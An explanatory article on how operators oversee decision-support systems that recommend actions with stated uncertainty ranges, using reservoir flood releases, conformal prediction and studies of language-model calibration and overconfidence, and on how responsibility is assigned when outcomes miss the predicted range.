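# Overseeing decision-support systems that propose actions with stated uncertainty, and accountability when outcomes diverge

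## What the system proposes, what the operator approves and what can diverge

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks actions, while a person makes the decision. Organisations have used such systems since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early ones relied on complex decision trees, to which developers gradually added knowledge of the field. Developers now tend to train the software on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Doctors use these systems for diagnosis and treatment, loan officers for assessing an applicant's credit, air traffic controllers for keeping aircraft apart, dam engineers for deciding how much water to release before a storm, and military staffs for making plans and selecting targets.

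Results are much easier to predict in some of these fields than in others. A river follows physical laws that a model can approximate. By contrast, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a review of military systems that nobody has accurate models of human behaviour or directly observed data on it, and that no computation can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what the enemy will do. Predictions about rivers can also be wrong, so some systems attach a probability to each recommendation or give a range for the outcome. Sooner or later an outcome falls outside its range, and somebody asks whether the fault lies with the person who approved the action, the people who carried it out, the firm that built the software, or nobody.

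### Two release schedules

In an invented example, a storm is approaching and a decision-support system offers a reservoir operator two release schedules. Under schedule A, the reservoir releases 400 cubic metres a second, plus or minus 20, from 18:00 to 06:00, and the system gives a 90% range of 4.1 to 4.9 m for the river's peak downstream. Under schedule B, the release starts at midnight at 700 cubic metres a second, and the 90% range is 3.8 to 5.6 m. The operator approves A, and the river peaks at 5.2 m.

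A course of action is one complete option: what to do, who does it, when, and within what limits. Schedule A becomes a course of action once it specifies the gate crew. A proposal is a course of action together with the outcome the system predicts for it and the uncertainty of that prediction. The stated range is the interval that, according to the system, will contain the outcome with a given probability. In other fields it may be a set, such as three possible diagnoses. An outcome outside the range is a miss, such as the river reaching 5.2 m, which is 0.3 m above the top of A's range. The 20 cubic metres either way are a tolerance, which limits what people and machines do rather than predicting what the river will do. The flow can differ from 400 by that much and still count as what the operator approved.

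The operator here is the person who reviews a proposal and accepts, changes or rejects it. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, instead applies "operator" to providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. That list does not include the engineer who reviews the proposals. The Act's "provider" is the developer, which builds or supplies the system, and its "deployer" is the deploying organisation, which uses the system and employs the engineer.

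The midpoints of the two ranges are close, at 4.5 m for A and 4.7 m for B, but A's range is 0.8 m wide and B's is 1.8 m. B therefore has some chance of a lower peak than anything in A's range, and some chance of a much higher one. An operator who most wants to avoid a peak above 5 m has good reason to choose A. The operator has to judge which risk to bear, because that judgement is not part of the forecast.

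A release schedule alters how much the river downstream can vary, as well as how high it is likely to run, so one storm can carry two different uncertainties. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) builds this effect into a scheduling model for a chain of hydropower dams and tests it on streamflow data from the Lower Columbia River. Compared with a version that held uncertainty fixed whatever the upstream dams released, the model cut an index of violated limits by up to 34.2% and generated up to 12.8 gigawatt-hours more over a year in the settings tested. These are the best results from a simulation, and actual dams might gain less. Still, a range applies only to the schedule for which the system computed it, so if the gates depart from Schedule A, A's range no longer applies to that night.

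### Where advice ends

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the tasks machines can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A decision-support system does the first two and part of the third. It works out the options and may rank them, but a person picks one. A system that also executes the action does all four. If the same forecasting software were connected to the gate motors and followed its own top-ranked schedule, nobody would approve Schedule A that evening, though somebody would have approved the arrangement, perhaps months earlier, without knowing about this storm.

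Wood and colleagues similarly distinguish military software that nominates targets from weapons that act on their own. They argue that a criticism of one does not always apply to the other.

The line between decision support and automation can be unclear in practice. If a motor carries out Schedule A after the operator has approved it, the system is still decision support, because a person chose the schedule. If the software instead opens the gates unless the operator objects within five minutes, a person still formally decides, but whether that is a real decision depends on how much anyone can check in that time. Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that automation changes what people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine, even where it seems only to take work away.

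### One decision, from the gauges to the river

Lake Mendocino in northern California is a real counterpart of the invented dam. The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the reservoir and operates it for flood control, while a local agency, Sonoma Water, operates it for water supply (Delaney, Konieczki and colleagues, *A Risk-Based Decision Support System for Flood Operations of Lake Mendocino*, 2020).

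People shape the data from the start. Forecasters at the National Weather Service predict how much water will flow into Lake Mendocino, and they adjust the computer models' rainfall predictions by hand. According to *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020), such manual forecasts have historically added 10 to 30 percent in value, depending on the model and the conditions.

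A program called Ensemble Forecast Operations then turns the forecasts into a proposal. It runs many versions of the coming 15 days (61 in the developers' tests) through a simulation of the reservoir, works out the risk that storage will pass a set limit, and computes releases that keep this risk within a tolerance. *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools*, from CW3E, a weather and water research centre at UC San Diego, describes how the developers tried 1,773 candidate settings for this tolerance on the years 1985 to 2010. They gave a score of zero to every setting that sent water over the emergency spillway in the simulation, because reservoir operators had expressed a strong aversion to this. The two settings with the highest score allowed no risk for the first four days. An operator who accepts the program's schedule today also accepts that preference, even if nobody has told them about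 it.

CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions* (2020) credits Chris Delaney, an engineer at Sonoma Water, with leading the work, with contributions from the Corps and others. The deploying organisation therefore helped to build the tool, and Sonoma Water, whose engineer led the work, benefits when the lake keeps more water. These ties need not have biased the tool, but anyone assigning responsibility after a flood would want to know about them.

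At the review stage, the interface that Jasperse and colleagues describe gives the engineer three options: the releases that the dam's water control manual prescribes, the releases that the risk-based program recommends, and a pattern that the engineer enters by hand. The engineer can edit the releases for single periods, run a simulation to see the effect on the lake and on places downstream, and try again. A separate model checks that every release respects the manual's rules and the dam's physical limits.

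Only the Corps' San Francisco District can select a release schedule and transmit it. The transmission does not move the gates; it goes to the river forecasters, who need the planned releases to predict flows downstream. The diagram in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Jasperse, 2022) shows that the cycle then starts again with new observations, so a question about what the operator approved must specify a time.

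The outcome comes last, after a delay. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) reports that released water takes one to three days to flow past Guerneville, the flood-prone town downstream. By then, tributaries and later rain have added to it.

For most of the dam's history, the engineer had fewer decisions to justify. Nick Malasavage of the San Francisco District says in Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) that under the old rules the Corps inevitably had to release water to make room for the next storm, whatever the coming weather. In October 2025 the Corps approved a revised manual, its first to formally include the flexibility to use forecasts. The manual lets the district hold an additional 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) at its own discretion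 when forecasts and decision-support tools indicate that this is safe. An engineer who holds water back because of a forecast has made a choice and can't simply point to a fixed rule, so other people may fairly ask for the reasons. The forecast may not include a range of outcomes. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* notice, which concerns the draft environmental assessment, bases the discretion on a five-day deterministic forecast, which predicts a single course for the flow.

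Language models are beginning to be used in the same chain. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a workflow in which they compare current rainfall, wetness and river conditions with past floods and estimate plausible ranges for a flood's peak and volume. These ranges guide the settings of a conventional hydrological model, and human forecasters review its forecast before any warning goes out. In tests on the South Yamhill River basin, the observed peaks and volumes fell inside the ranges. This is encouraging, but any sufficiently wide ranges would also have contained them.

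### Two questions about one night

On the morning after the 5.2 m peak, an investigator at the invented dam has to establish whether the actions matched the approved proposal and whether the outcome fell in the stated range. The investigator checks the gate records for the first and the river gauge for the second, and can't deduce either answer from the other. The four possible combinations are shown here, each with a case under Schedule A.

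| What happened at the gates | River's peak | Actions matched the approval? | Outcome in the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flow stays between 385 and 415 all night | 4.6 m | Yes | Yes |
| The flow stays between 385 and 415 all night | 5.2 m | Yes | No |
| A gate sticks and the flow runs at 470 for three hours | 4.7 m | No | Yes |
| The crew opens the gates at 21:00 instead of 18:00 | 5.2 m | No | No |

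The stuck gate is the case people are most likely to overlook, because nothing bad came of it. The river stayed in the range through luck or because there was room to spare, and unless someone compares the actual flow with the flow the operator approved, the gate will stick again in a worse storm.

The system computed its range for a release that began at 18:00, but the release began three hours late. Counting the night as a failed forecast would therefore be unfair to the developer and would distort any later tally of how often the ranges hold. The delay also didn't necessarily raise the river, which might have reached 5.2 m anyway.

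If the gates moved as the operator approved and the river still left the predicted range, the next thing to examine is the forecast. Something similar happened at Lake Mendocino in February 2019, when the forecasts did not predict that a storm would stall over the basin and the operators had less warning than usual. Jasperse and colleagues report that the operators still managed levels and releases safely, so a poor forecast need not lead to harm at the dam. Forecasts can also be too high. In December 2014 the predicted peak at Guerneville rose by 8 feet (2.4 m) between the forecasts of 8 and 10 December, and the later forecast turned out to be several feet too high. A river that stays lower than predicted rarely prompts an inquiry, but under Schedule A a peak of 3.9 m would be as much a miss as one of 5.2 m. Counting only the misses that caused damage gives a distorted picture of the system.

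The river's peak of 5.2 m under Schedule A does not show that the operator should have chosen Schedule B, even though it lies inside B's range. B's range includes 5.2 m because it is so wide. The same rain might have pushed the river even higher under B, but nobody can observe that outcome because the operator chose A.

### Why a 90% range has to miss

If a developer claims that 90% of outcomes will fall inside the stated ranges, about 10% should fall outside. If none did over hundreds of decisions, the claim would be wrong, and the operators would have been working with wider ranges than necessary.

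Misses add up faster than people expect. If each range has a 10% chance of missing, and misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* decisions is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For 20 decisions that is about 88%, with two misses expected on average. An operator who gets through a busy winter without a miss has been rather lucky. Independence is a doubtful assumption, however, because storms in the same season are forecast with the same models. Misses may well cluster, which would make a run of three bad nights less unusual than the formula suggests.

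A miss is some evidence of a fault. Suppose that a sound system misses 10% of the time and a faulty one 40%, and that before the storm an investigator put the chance of a fault at 10%. A miss is four times as likely from the faulty system, so the odds of a fault rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. That is reason to examine the system's other forecasts, but it is well short of a finding of fault.

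A miss has even less bearing on the operator's conduct. Whether approving Schedule A was sensible or careless depends on what was on the screen and what the operator knew at the time, not on the height of the river the next morning. For the same reason, an operator who approves a schedule without reading it is careless even if the range misses by pure chance.

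## How a stated range is produced and what it promises

The developer could have produced Schedule A's range of 4.1 to 4.9 m by running a flood model dozens of times, measuring the errors in earlier forecasts, or asking a language model for two numbers. The operator sees the same range in each case, but the methods fail in different circumstances, and some support a claim of 90% much better than others.

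### Many runs of a simulation

An ensemble is a set of simulations of one event that differ slightly in their starting conditions or their rainfall. One way to get a 90% range from 61 runs, the number in the Lake Mendocino tests, is to sort the simulated peaks and discard the three lowest and the three highest. The range then runs from the lowest to the highest of the remaining 55 peaks, which come from 90.2% of the runs.

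An ensemble's range widens and narrows with the weather. If a small change in the storm's track makes a large difference to the river, the runs spread out. But the calculation treats the share of runs that predict an outcome as the probability of that outcome, which works only if the runs differ from one another about as much as the real river might differ from them. If all 61 runs use a map of the river channel that predates a new levee, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and doing 600 runs with the same map won't help.

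Engineers also use digital twins, which are simulations updated with live measurements from a physical system, to compare actions. Results must arrive in time to act on, so developers may replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation that has errors of its own. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out that developers commonly test how accurate these approximations are, but not what they contribute to the eventual decision. They also argue for continual checks, since the physical system changes after the model is finished, as when a river bed silts up.

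### The spread of past errors

To produce a statistical prediction interval, the developer fits a model to past storms, measures the errors that remain and assumes that future errors will follow a known pattern, often the bell curve. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations (a common measure of spread) of its centre. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.24 m, the 90% range is 4.5 m plus or minus 0.39 m, which is almost exactly Schedule A's.

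In practice such intervals often contain fewer outcomes than they should. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026), which concerns swings in financial markets, gives one reason, which is that the standard formula leaves out the error in estimating the model itself. A different set of past storms would have produced a slightly different model and forecast. If this estimation error is independent of the error already counted and has a standard deviation of 0.12 m, the total standard deviation becomes √(0.24² + 0.12²), or about 0.27 m, and the supposed 90% range contains the outcome about 86% of the time. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and very large errors may be more common than the curve predicts.

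### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, does not rely on the bell curve. Its common "split" version works with any forecasting model, but it needs a set of past cases that the developer did not use to fit the model.

1. Set aside 19 past storms and fit the model to the others.
2. Forecast the peak for each of the 19, and note the absolute error, which is the distance between forecast and river in either direction.
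3. Sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Add one to the number of errors and multiply by the target: (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. (If the result is not a whole number, round it up.) Take the 18th smallest error, say 0.4 m.
5. Forecast the new storm's peak, say 4.5 m, and go 0.4 m down and up. The range is 4.1 to 4.9 m.

The extra one counts the new storm's own error, which makes 20 errors in all. If the new storm is of the same sort as the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th in size. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the old errors is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%. Using the 17th smallest, because 90% of 19 is about 17, would give only 85%.

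The forecast missed the 5.2 m peak by 0.7 m. If the largest of the 19 old errors was 0.6 m, the new error is the largest of the 20. An ordinary storm had a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest error, so an investigator can't tell from the rank alone whether this happened by chance or because the storm was different.

The argument holds even for a poor model, whose large errors make its ranges wide, but those ranges contain the outcome just as often. The method does need enough past cases. For a 90% range based on eight past errors, (8 + 1) × 0.9 is 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so the range has no finite ends. A finite 90% range needs at least nine past errors, and a finite 99% range needs at least 99. A developer who offers 99% ranges based on 40 floods is relying on some further assumption, and an operator might reasonably ask what it is.

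In this simplest form, the method also extends every range the same 0.4 m either way, so it could not have produced Schedule B's range, which extends 0.9 m from its midpoint. To produce that range, the developer would have to keep a separate list of errors for late, heavy releases, or measure each error relative to how hard the storm was to forecast.

The same reasoning can produce sets of diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who uses an image-recognition model to help assess a photograph of a patient's skin. For each past patient, the software calculates a score by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct condition, so a high score means the model did badly. The software finds the cut-off as in step 4, then lists every condition for the new patient that scores at or below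 it. The list might contain melanoma and psoriasis. It doesn't show which is more likely, so the doctor has to decide how to choose between them. Whether doctors choose better with such a list has to be tested separately in experiments.

### What the 90% is an average of

Every rank is equally likely under an assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 20 storms into a different order would not change their joint probabilities. Under this assumption, the new storm is statistically no different from the others.

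An unprecedented storm breaks this assumption. Suppose none of the 19 storms brought more than 150 mm of rain, and the new one brings 300 mm onto saturated ground. The model has no data from such conditions, and its error will probably be larger than most of the old ones. The screen still shows a 90% chance that the river will stay between 4.1 and 4.9 m, but the real chance might be 50% or 10%, and the 19 old errors contain no information about which.

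Smaller changes can have the same effect. Forecast errors from Lake Mendocino's years under the old release rules may be a poor guide to errors under the 2025 manual. CSET likewise warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Hullman and colleagues describe partial remedies that statisticians have developed. Some give more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. Others adjust the ranges after recent misses, which is too late for the storms that caused those misses.

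Even for ordinary storms, the 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 storms that the developer might have collected. A developer whose 19 storms were unusually easy to forecast will produce ranges that are too narrow until someone updates the list. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, under standard conditions, the long-run coverage from one particular list follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives its parameters, which are 18 and 2 for 19 past errors and a 90% target. Coverage therefore has about a 42% chance of being below 90% and about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 999 past errors, it would almost certainly lie between 87% and 93%.

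The 90% is also an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose that of 1,000 storms, 900 are moderate and 100 are severe. If the ranges hold for 95% of the moderate storms and only 45% of the severe ones, they hold for 855 + 45 = 900 storms, as the developer claims. But an operator who relies on the 90% during severe storms will find that the ranges fail 55% of the time. Averages over time can mislead in the same way. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) observes that average coverage does not distinguish a steady method from one that alternates between covering too much and too little.

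No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual storm without assumptions about how the data arise. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe conformal ranges as personalised despite this limit. A developer can aim for 90% coverage within chosen groups, such as severe storms, but each group then needs its own past cases, which are scarce for severe storms.

### Asking a language model

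A language model can supply a range without an ensemble or list of errors. The developer's prompt asks for a 90% range, and the model writes two numbers. Researchers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, but commercial services often withhold these probabilities. Much of the recent evidence therefore concerns the numbers that models write.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles, all published before the answers came out. Their 90% ranges contained the right answer between 61.5% of the time (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Most models exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but most fell below 65%, and several below 50%, when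 it was above 100,000. The widths were somewhat informative, since models tended to give wider ranges where their central estimates were worse. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors.

Asking a model for a higher confidence level may barely change how often its ranges contain the true value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small, inexpensive models for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Extra information may not fix the overconfidence either. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), nominal 80% ranges for the results of experiments held only 45.8% to 53.5% of the time, depending on the context supplied, although fuller context made the ranges about 21%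 wider.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges using questions with known answers. They measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range and used the split conformal rule to decide how much to widen the ranges for new questions. Coverage then came close to the stated levels. A developer who has similar cases with known outcomes can therefore use a language model to produce ranges. The correction again depends on exchangeability, so it cannot be relied on in the unprecedented storm.

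Some proposals come with a probability of success instead of a range, and that probability can be far off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with software tools. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

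| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling models to look for bugs before giving an estimate made them less overconfident, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so it did not help distinguish the two. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. All of them were too optimistic, by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on one of the two test sets.

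Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its probabilities were far too high, though they tended to be higher for the problems it solved than for those it didn't. The selection may explain part of the excess, because choosing the problems with the highest estimates picks out many whose estimates are too high. A decision-support system that lists the option with the best predicted outcome first makes a similar selection.

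*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Across 11 models, confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. In one test, they had to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. They put the chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when it was really 9.6%. Over the whole test, however, the models sold as reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence against a true rate of 54.2%, while the ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%.

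*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, and the best two matched a human volunteer, all three with a Brier score of about 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among the four answers and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The comparison with people is limited because there was only one volunteer, who had a minute per question. The Brier score also rewards knowing the answers as well as knowing how likely one is to be right.

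None of these tests involved a dam or a hospital, and newer versions of many of the models now exist. But where researchers varied the difficulty, the models were most overconfident on the hard questions, which is where an operator most needs a reliable range. A developer who has not compared the model's figures with known outcomes has little basis for putting a percentage next to a proposal.

### Several ranges at once

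A proposal may give separate 90% ranges for the river's peak, the lake's level and the time the road floods. The chance that all three hold can be well below 90%, though an operator may read the ranges as a 90% chance that everything goes as predicted. If the three are independent, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. It could be as low as 70%, if no two ranges ever miss together, or as high as 90%, if all three always miss together. The operator cannot tell from the individual ranges which case applies. With ten independent ranges, the chance that all hold is about 35%.

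The developer can fix this by raising the coverage level of each range. If three ranges each have 96.7% coverage, all three will hold at least 90% of the time, however their misses are related, because their chances of a miss add up to no more than 10%. This makes the ranges wider and requires a longer record. Split conformal prediction needs at least 29 past errors for a 96.7% range, compared with nine for a 90% range.

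### What happens if we act

A range holds only for the action as approved, so the system has to predict how the river would respond if the crew carried out Schedule B's late, heavy release. Records of past storms do not show this directly, even if they include many such releases.

Suppose operators have usually made heavy releases before severe storms and light releases before mild ones. The river peaked at 4.9 m on average after heavy releases and 4.1 m after light ones. Software that learned only this association would predict a lower river tonight if the operator released less. But the storms caused the high peaks, and the heavy releases may have reduced them by making room in the reservoir. The software estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y among cases where people happened to take action X. The operator needs P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen.

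Comparing storms of equal severity solves the problem if the records include everything that influenced both the release and the river. If they leave something out, more data of the same kind may not help. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives an invented example in which farmers decide whether to irrigate partly according to how permeable the subsoil is. Nobody has measured permeability, which also affects erosion. Nobody can work out the average effect of irrigation on erosion from these data, so the correct answer is to decline to estimate it. Of the six AI models whose reasoning on this case the paper prints, four wrongly concluded that the effect could be worked out.

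When an effect can be worked out, the ranges still tend to be too narrow. *CausalDS*, by Leban and colleagues, uses artificial data, so the true effects are known. Across 12 models, 95% ranges for effects and related quantities contained the true value 39% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 46%. Much of the material was deliberately hard, but the share across models was 56% on the exam modelled on real research. It fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the noisiest measurements. In 72% of the misses, the central estimate was about right but the range was too narrow. A typical range of this kind would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value.

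Conformal prediction does not remove the problem, because the list of past errors covers only the options that operators chose. Nobody learns how wrong the forecast for a rejected schedule was. Randomised trials in medicine avoid this problem by assigning drugs to patients at random, but no dam operator would choose a flood release at random. A physical model is the better solution for a river because it calculates the effect of opening the gates from the movement of water, rather than estimating it from past operators' choices.

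### Predictions about people

Forecasts of human behaviour have no such laws to rely on. Suppose a military system estimates whether an enemy unit will withdraw if its supply road is cut. A statistical range would need a list of comparable occasions with known outcomes, but CSET points out that data about combat are scarce and that deception and the placement of sensors distort them. If the enemy also guesses what the other side expects and changes its behaviour, the past occasions would not be exchangeable with the new one, even if there were 19 of them. Software can still display "70 to 85%", but those figures express a judgement by a person or a language model, and a plain list of what the enemy might do would be less misleading.

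Some predictions about people have a much firmer basis. A bank that has lent to 50,000 similar borrowers knows how many of them repaid, and it can give a sound range for the share of next year's borrowers who will default, as long as the economy stays much the same. Michael and colleagues could check the models' guesses about lifespans against the death rates the US government publishes for large groups. The bank and the government both have a long record of similar cases, but no one has such a record for an enemy commander's next move. The basis for forecasting the unprecedented storm is somewhere in between, because physical laws still limit where the water can go, but there is no record of how wrong the forecasts are when that much rain falls.

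## How options and ranges are shown, and what operators do with them

The system could show the reservoir operator the 61 simulated versions of the storm as one recommended schedule, a range, a plot of 61 dots or the word "likely". The calculation behind each display is the same, but the operator learns different things from each and so may choose a different schedule.

### Six ways to show a forecast

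Suppose the road beside the river floods at 5 m, and the river stays below 5 m in 59 of the 61 runs under Schedule A. The table shows how different displays might present this result. For the set of possible answers, it uses the earlier example of a patient's skin photograph, because sets suit diagnoses better than river levels.

| Display | On the screen | What the operator can infer | What remains hidden |
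|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a confidence score | Schedule A, 97% | The software prefers A | What the 97% measures, and how B compares |
| Ranked list | 1. Schedule A; 2. Schedule B | The software prefers A to B | Whether A is much better or barely better |
| Interval | 4.1 to 4.9 m, 90% | How much the peak might vary | The chance of reaching 5 m, and how large a miss might be |
| Set of possible answers | Melanoma, psoriasis | Which conditions the software has not ruled out | Which condition is more likely |
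| Frequency plot | 61 dots, two of them above 5 m | The share of runs above any chosen level | Errors that all the runs have in common |
| Words | The road will likely stay dry | A dry road is more probable than a flooded one | Whether "likely" means 60% or 97% |

The 97% could be the share of runs in which the road stays dry, the chance that A is the better schedule, or a confidence figure that a language model generated when prompted for one. An operator who mistakes the chance of a dry road for the chance that A is the better schedule has little reason to look at B.

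A ranked list is more useful if it indicates how far apart its entries are. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave doctors a simulated system that recommended drug doses and described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the software's own estimate.

The choice between an interval and a frequency plot depends on whether the operator has a particular level in mind. Schedule A's range stops at 4.9 m, so it gives no probability for a peak above 5 m. On the plot, the operator can count two dots out of 61 above that level, or about 3%, and can see whether the worst runs end at 5.1 m or at 6 m. Intervals also confuse specialists. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which scientists misread 95% confidence intervals, and describe the common mistake of applying the 95% to the one interval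 at hand.

Verbal labels such as "unlikely" are quick to read but hard to test afterwards. If the road floods after the system labelled flooding unlikely, the developer can reply that unlikely things happen, and without a stated probability nobody can check how often such events should occur. Small differences in phrasing also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a language model's wrong answers more than "There is an uncertainty, but..." did.

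### Options that never reach the screen

None of these displays shows what the software discarded earlier. Suppose it simulated 40 schedules and removed every one that would leave the lake too low for the summer's water supply. One of the removed schedules, Schedule C, had a 90% range of 3.6 to 4.3 m. An operator who would accept a water shortage to protect the town cannot choose C, and can't tell that somebody has already put the water supply first. A line stating that the software removed 38 schedules, and why, would at least prompt the operator to question that priority. The designer could also show the removed schedules greyed out, which may affect how responsible operators feel for their choice.

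Sets of diagnoses raise the same problem, because a set with 90% coverage omits the correct diagnosis in about one case in ten. Some researchers have required experts to choose from the set. Others have let experts choose outside it, using what *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) calls a lenient set. Doctors who must choose from a 90% set can be right at most 90% of the time. This requirement may still help doctors who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, but it prevents an excellent doctor from correcting the software when the set omits the right diagnosis.

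### Whether seeing the uncertainty helps

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered trial, recording their plan in advance. They paid 450 members of the public to do one of three tasks: name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, or say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group worked without help, another saw a model's three most likely answers, and the third saw a conformal set, which contained fewer answers when the model was more certain. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of set contained the correct answer, and told participants that rate.

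On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed options. The differences were between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call medium-sized. On the Reddit comments, for example, people got 59.1% right with conformal sets and 55.4% with three options. People were not consistently faster with conformal sets.

The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.68 and 2.49 answers, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the signal of uncertainty rather than from having fewer answers to consider. People gained most when the set contained a single answer. Such a set looks much like an ordinary recommendation, except that the operator knows the system would have listed more answers if it had been less certain.

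Participants were free to choose an answer outside the set. When shown conformal sets, they chose an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, within about a percentage point of the stated coverage. This suggests they took the coverage figure seriously, but they may not have chosen outside answers in the right cases. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was right more often than people were with any kind of help, so an organisation that only wanted the most correct labels would have done better to use the model alone. For the Reddit comments, the model got 67.2% right.

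However, correct labels are an incomplete measure of good decisions. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma but follows up as if it were melanoma, because a delay would be so harmful if it were. The doctor may be acting sensibly even if the diagnosis turns out to be psoriasis, but an experiment that counts correct labels would record an error. To weigh the two conditions properly, the doctor needs to know whether the chance of melanoma is 2% or 40%, and the set doesn't include that probability. This is the main reason Hullman and colleagues doubt that sets are the best form of support. They mention a theoretical result that sets are ideal for people who want to protect themselves against the worst case, but not every doctor has that goal.

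A dam operator has a further reason for caution. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that work on the value of prediction sets relies on the premise that the action does not affect the outcome. That holds for a diagnosis, but a flood release changes the outcome being predicted.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Twenty-seven people worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, and they could revise their choice each time. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed average confidence. Seeing the explanation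 raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale of 1 to 5 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

Cohen and colleagues then compared displays in two further experiments, choosing the questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. With 100 people and the visual puzzles, those who saw a probability for each possible answer scored highest, at 60.5%, but the differences between the AI displays were small enough to be chance. With 80 people and logic questions from the American law school admission test, the order changed:

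| What people saw with the logic questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 48.5% |
| The answer and a probability for each option | 47.0% |
| The answer and an explanation written by an expert | 55.5% |
| The answer and an explanation written by a language model | 72.5% |

In this experiment, the language model's explanations helped people a great deal, but probabilities did not help. A plausible reason is that readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question, while an explanation of a visual pattern is harder to check. But each group had only 20 people, and a single experiment of that size is not conclusive.

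The visual puzzle results suggest that people may not use all the information in probabilities. The researchers calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was much higher than the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This rule would have scored 69.5%, while people who saw the same probabilities scored 60.5%. Because the researchers devised the rule afterwards and tested it on the same responses, it would probably do worse on new ones.

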